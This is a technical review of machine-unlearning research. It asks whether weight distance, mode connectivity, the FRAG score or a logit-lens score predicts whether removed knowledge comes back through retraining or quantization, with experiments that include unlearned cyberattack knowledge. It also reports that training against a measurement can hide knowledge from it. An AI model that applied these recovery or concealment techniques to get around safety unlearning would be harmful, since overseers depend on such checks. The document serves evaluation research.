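In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the removed pictures. This gave them a clear standard for success, because an ideal unlearning method would match the retrained network. In the main experiments, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They chose atypical airplanes, because a network recognises a typical one whether or not it trained on that picture. A network retrained without the 500 classified slightly under half of them correctly.

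Three unlearning methods each brought accuracy on the removed pictures to about 50%. Random Relabeling trains on random labels for those pictures, Circuit Breakers changes the network's internal representations of them, and SCRUB pushes the outputs on them away from the original outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each network for ten more passes through the retained pictures only. The unlearned networks' accuracy on the removed pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's stayed at about 50%. The retained pictures did not supply the missing information to the retrained network, so the unlearned networks must have kept it in their weights.

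This was hard to predict from the outputs. A simple membership-inference attack uses the network's loss on a picture to guess whether that picture was in the training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained network, compared with 50% for random guessing. A more sophisticated attack might do better. *UNO* (2025) reports that an image generator's behaviour just after unlearning does not show how well it will resist relearning. Both results are consistent with the experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, where two students with nearly the same outputs relearned at different speeds.

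### Distance and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues measured each network's Euclidean (L2) distance from the original. The methods that failed under relearning had moved the weights only a little. L1 Sparse and Catastrophic Forgetting, which train on the retained pictures while shrinking the weights, had moved them further and resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues present the distances in a bar chart without a correlation coefficient and ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to say how strong the relationship is.

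Their other predictor was linear mode connectivity, which *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines using the straight line between two networks in weight space. If E is a network's error, the barrier between θ and θ′ is

max over λ of E((1 − λ)θ + λθ′) − ½(E(θ) + E(θ′)), with λ between 0 and 1.

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, so that their weights can be mixed in any proportion without much loss of performance. The original classifier and the SCRUB network were connected. A high barrier separated the original from the retrained network, even though both had started from the same random weights. Barriers also separated the original from the networks produced by methods with some resistance to relearning.

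A barrier can separate two networks with identical outputs. The network in the earlier example computes 3|x| with input weights 3 and −3. Swapping its neurons gives weights −3 and 3, and halfway between the two networks both weights are zero. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other removes this barrier, and *BUMP* (2026) describes the same effect in trained networks. The problem is less serious for a network and its own unlearned version because their neurons start in the same order.

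Siddiqui and colleagues found L2 distance to be a more reliable predictor than the barrier of whether unlearned material comes back. The barrier still has an advantage, because rescaling the neurons of the original and the unlearned network by the same factors changes the L2 distance but not the barrier. The same rescaling applies to every network on the line between them, so the errors along the line stay the same.

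### Pushing the weights away

If distance causes resistance, increasing it on purpose should help. Siddiqui and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. In outline, it minimises

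(loss on retained pictures) − μ · ‖θ′ − θ‖,

where μ sets how strongly it pushes the weights away. A third method, CBFT, tries to create a barrier by raising the loss halfway between the two networks.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning best. CBFT created a large barrier but moved the weights less, and resisted less well on CIFAR-10, although it did well on CIFAR-100. These figures compare Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting when relearning used only retained pictures:

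| Method | Passes of unlearning | Accuracy on removed pictures, before relearning | After relearning | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 93.71% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 30 | 77.75% | 93.63% | 93.22% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% | 92.80% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.50% | 61.07% | 90.14% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.75% | 58.59% | 89.64% |

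This is stronger evidence than a correlation among existing methods, because the experimenters changed the distance themselves. But the methods that resisted best also had the lowest test accuracy, so some of the resistance may come from general damage. The results also depended on the settings. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning on the larger ResNet-34 when it used settings carried over from ResNet-18. On a set of higher-resolution pictures, the network it produced still classified 84% of the removed pictures correctly before relearning, compared with 68% for the retrained network, so it had hardly unlearned them.

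Rescaling might also explain why Weight Dist Reg resists relearning. In a ResNet, multiplying the weights of a layer that feeds into batch normalization by five moves them a long way but leaves the function unchanged. Each later training step at the same learning rate then changes the layer by a smaller fraction, so the network relearns more slowly without having lost anything. Siddiqui and colleagues do not report whether the weights grew in this way. Growth cannot explain why Catastrophic Forgetting resists relearning, because that method shrinks the weights, which should make later training faster.

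### The same distance with different results

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested L2 distance on language models. They mainly used Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Each model unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They measured what remained as the share of an answer the model could complete by itself, so a model that needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.25. They measured the return of unlearned material as the rise in this score after one pass of further training on the forgotten material, the retained material, or both.

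The table gives the distance, the average return over the three kinds of training, and an alignment score explained below. NPO makes the forgotten answers less likely, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of them. Both are dense methods, which change most weights slightly. Selective Pruning and FRP (Chen and colleagues' own method) set a small share of the weights to zero.

| Model | Method | L2 distance | Average return | Alignment score × 100 |
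|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | NPO | 0.748 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| 1B | RMU | 0.769 | 0.420 | 0.004 |
| 1B | Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.079 | 0.393 |
| 1B | FRP | 111.5 | 0.029 | 3.159 |
| 3B | NPO | 1.506 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 3B | RMU | 1.488 | 0.284 | 0.007 |
| 3B | Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.204 | 0.941 |
| 3B | FRP | 182.2 | 0.049 | 3.538 |

On the 1B model, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, yet more than three times as much unlearned material came back after RMU. On the 3B model, Selective Pruning moved the weights 127 times as far as NPO, and nearly twice as much came back.

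Chen and colleagues then calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models by distance with their order by return. They used 30 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost their general abilities, and the training that combined forgotten and retained material. A good predictor of resistance should have a correlation close to −1:

| Predictor | 1B models | 3B models | Both sizes |
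|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | −0.56 | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| L2 distance, without FRP | −0.36 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Alignment score | −0.92 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Alignment score, without FRP | −0.85 | −0.71 | −0.74 |

With only 24 models left after removing FRP, the correlation of −0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. It also depends on the large gap in distance between pruning and the dense methods. Among the 18 models from the three dense methods (NPO, RMU and GradDiff), the correlation between the distances and returns listed by Chen and colleagues is +0.38, so more material tended to return when the distance was larger. One reason may be that some models had more to unlearn. When NPO had to remove more authors from the 1B model, the distance rose from 0.353 to 0.819 and then 1.065, and the return rose from 0.079 to 0.237 and then 0.300.

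Linear mode connectivity did no better. In Chen and colleagues' test, the barrier was zero for all 42 models that used FRP or a dense method, so it could not be used to rank them. Only Selective Pruning produced nonzero barriers.

Distance can also mislead when the weights are changed at random. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with about 14 billion weights, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The noise moved the weights by 404, close to the 443 for FRP. But accuracy on the questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training on retained material did not raise it. The noise had removed almost none of the knowledge, so there was little to recover, but someone judging by distance alone would rate this model as highly resistant to recovery.

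Weight Distortion, which worked well on images, also starts by adding noise. The results may differ because an atypical picture is a single memorised example that a little noise can destroy, whereas knowledge about cyberattacks draws on many examples and connects with much else in the model. Weight Distortion also trains on retained pictures after adding the noise, which may contribute to the difference.

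### Scoring where the weights moved

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten material and not those that matter for everything else. Computing it requires the original and the unlearned weights and a small sample of both the forgotten and the retained data, but no relearning.

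Let Wᵢⱼ be the original weight that carries input j to unit i in some layer. Running the original model on samples of forgotten and retained material gives the typical strength of each input, fⱼ and rⱼ. The importance of the weight for each kind of material is then

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · fⱼ/rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · rⱼ/fⱼ,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Let Dᵢⱼ be the square of the change in the weight. FRAG compares the pattern of changes with the two patterns of importance:

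FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The cosine of two lists of numbers is their dot product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and here it is computed over all the chosen layers together. Doubling every weight change leaves FRAG the same, so FRAG does not measure how far the weights moved.

For example, suppose there are two weights of size 1. The input to the first is four times as strong on forgotten material as on retained material, and the reverse is true for the second. Then F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives FRAG ≈ 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94, and changing only the second gives −0.94. Changing both equally gives zero, and random noise gives roughly zero.

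This might predict relearning because the gradient for Wᵢⱼ contains the strength of input j as a factor. If an input is zero on all the training data, gradient descent does not move the weights attached to it. For example, if unlearning sets to zero a weight whose input is active only when the model reads about a forgotten author, training on other authors gives no signal to restore that weight.

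But this argument covers only the first steps, since training also changes the earlier layers and may reactivate the input. The argument is also weaker for the optimiser Chen and colleagues used, a version of Adam. It scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with a weak input can move almost as far as one with a strong input. The argument applies best to training on retained material alone, but the correlations come from training that also included forgotten material, which makes those inputs active again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the combined material as the harder test. If FRAG predicts the outcome there, it must do so partly for some other reason.

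### Does the alignment score survive rescaling?

Rescaling a neuron leaves the activation ratios fⱼ/rⱼ unchanged, because it multiplies the neuron's output by the same factor on both kinds of material. It changes the weight sizes |Wᵢⱼ|, the squared changes, and the cosines calculated from them.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Its input is equally strong on both kinds of material but mostly negative on the retained kind, so its output is four times as strong on the forgotten kind. Then F = (1, 4) and R = (1, 0.25). If unlearning changes only the outgoing weight, FRAG is 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Now suppose the incoming weight is multiplied by 10 and the outgoing one divided by 10, both before and after unlearning. F becomes (10, 0.4), R becomes (10, 0.025), and FRAG falls to 0.04, although this rescaling changes neither the function before unlearning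 nor the function after it.

In a model with a billion weights, rescaling one neuron by a factor of ten would hardly change the total, but rescaling many neurons could change it noticeably. FRAG therefore fails the invariance test, as L2 distance does. One could leave out the weight sizes and replace the absolute change in each weight with the relative change. Rescaling would then leave every part of the measure unchanged, but Chen and colleagues do not test this version.

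### How good is the alignment score?

The strongest evidence for FRAG comes from comparing two methods that moved the 1B model by nearly the same distance, 120.1 for Selective Pruning and 122.8 for FRP. The return was 0.144 for Selective Pruning and 0.049 for FRP, so the location of the change seems to matter. But FRP also did more general damage in this comparison, which may account for some of the difference.

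FRAG needs an independent test as a predictor, because Chen and colleagues both proposed it and chose the models. They also designed FRP on the same principle, so they report correlations with and without FRP. They say that FRAG separates pruning from dense methods far better than it ranks dense methods among themselves. FRAG also fails on the pair that counts most clearly against distance, since RMU scores slightly higher than NPO on the 1B model. The noisy Qwen model scores 0.39 and the Qwen model unlearned with RMU scores only 0.19, although RMU had removed more.

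The correlations for FRAG also don't match the scores that Chen and colleagues list for individual models. Without FRP, the listed scores give the reported correlation of −0.10 for distance, but about −0.30 for FRAG instead of the reported −0.74. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because breaking every tie in FRAG's favour gives only −0.38. Perhaps they calculated the correlations from different scores. Until someone explains the difference, the reported −0.78 and −0.74 are weak support for FRAG.

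Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined internal values instead of weight changes. They translated the values in a model's middle layers into words and counted how often a forgotten author's name was among the top ten candidates when the model did not output it. They scored 398 unlearned models this way and tested relearning on some of them. The score's rank correlation was +0.35 with the amount of material that returned and −0.70 with the number of training steps needed for recovery. The score could not predict which individual facts would return. Neuron rescaling does not affect the score, because it leaves the values passed between layers unchanged, and the score can distinguish models with the same outputs.

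However, when Song and colleagues trained models to lower this score, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55 while the share of forgotten material that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had hidden the material from the measurement. L2 distance did better, at least in image classifiers, where deliberately increasing it usually made forgotten material harder to bring back.

### The distance to the original and the distance to the ability

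The minimal-modification criterion concerns the smallest change that restores an ability, whereas all these experiments measure the distance back to the original model. Returning to the original model would restore the ability, so the smallest change that does so can be no larger than this distance.

Rounding a network's weights can undo unlearning that moved them only a short distance. Storing a weight in fewer bits rounds it to the nearest of a few allowed values. If these are 0.25 apart, unlearning that moves a weight from 0.41 to 0.45 has no effect after rounding, because both become 0.5. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can bring back what a model had unlearned, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that language models tended to recover such knowledge at 4 bits per weight but not at 8. Siddiqui and colleagues saw no such recovery in their image classifiers.

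A long distance from the original weights doesn't guarantee that unlearned material will stay gone, because other weights that give the same ability may be much closer. Selective Pruning moved the 3B model by 192. Training on the forgotten answers then took about 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so three billion weights could move by at most about 0.0005 × √3,000,000,000 ≈ 27 in total, or about a seventh of the distance to the original. Much of the material still came back. The score on the forgotten answers rose from 0.187 to 0.431, while the same training raised the score of a model that had never seen them only from 0.064 to 0.085.

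Measuring the distance to the original model also requires a copy of the original. An evaluator checking an ordinary model for a latent ability usually has no earlier version that showed the ability, so they can't measure this distance.
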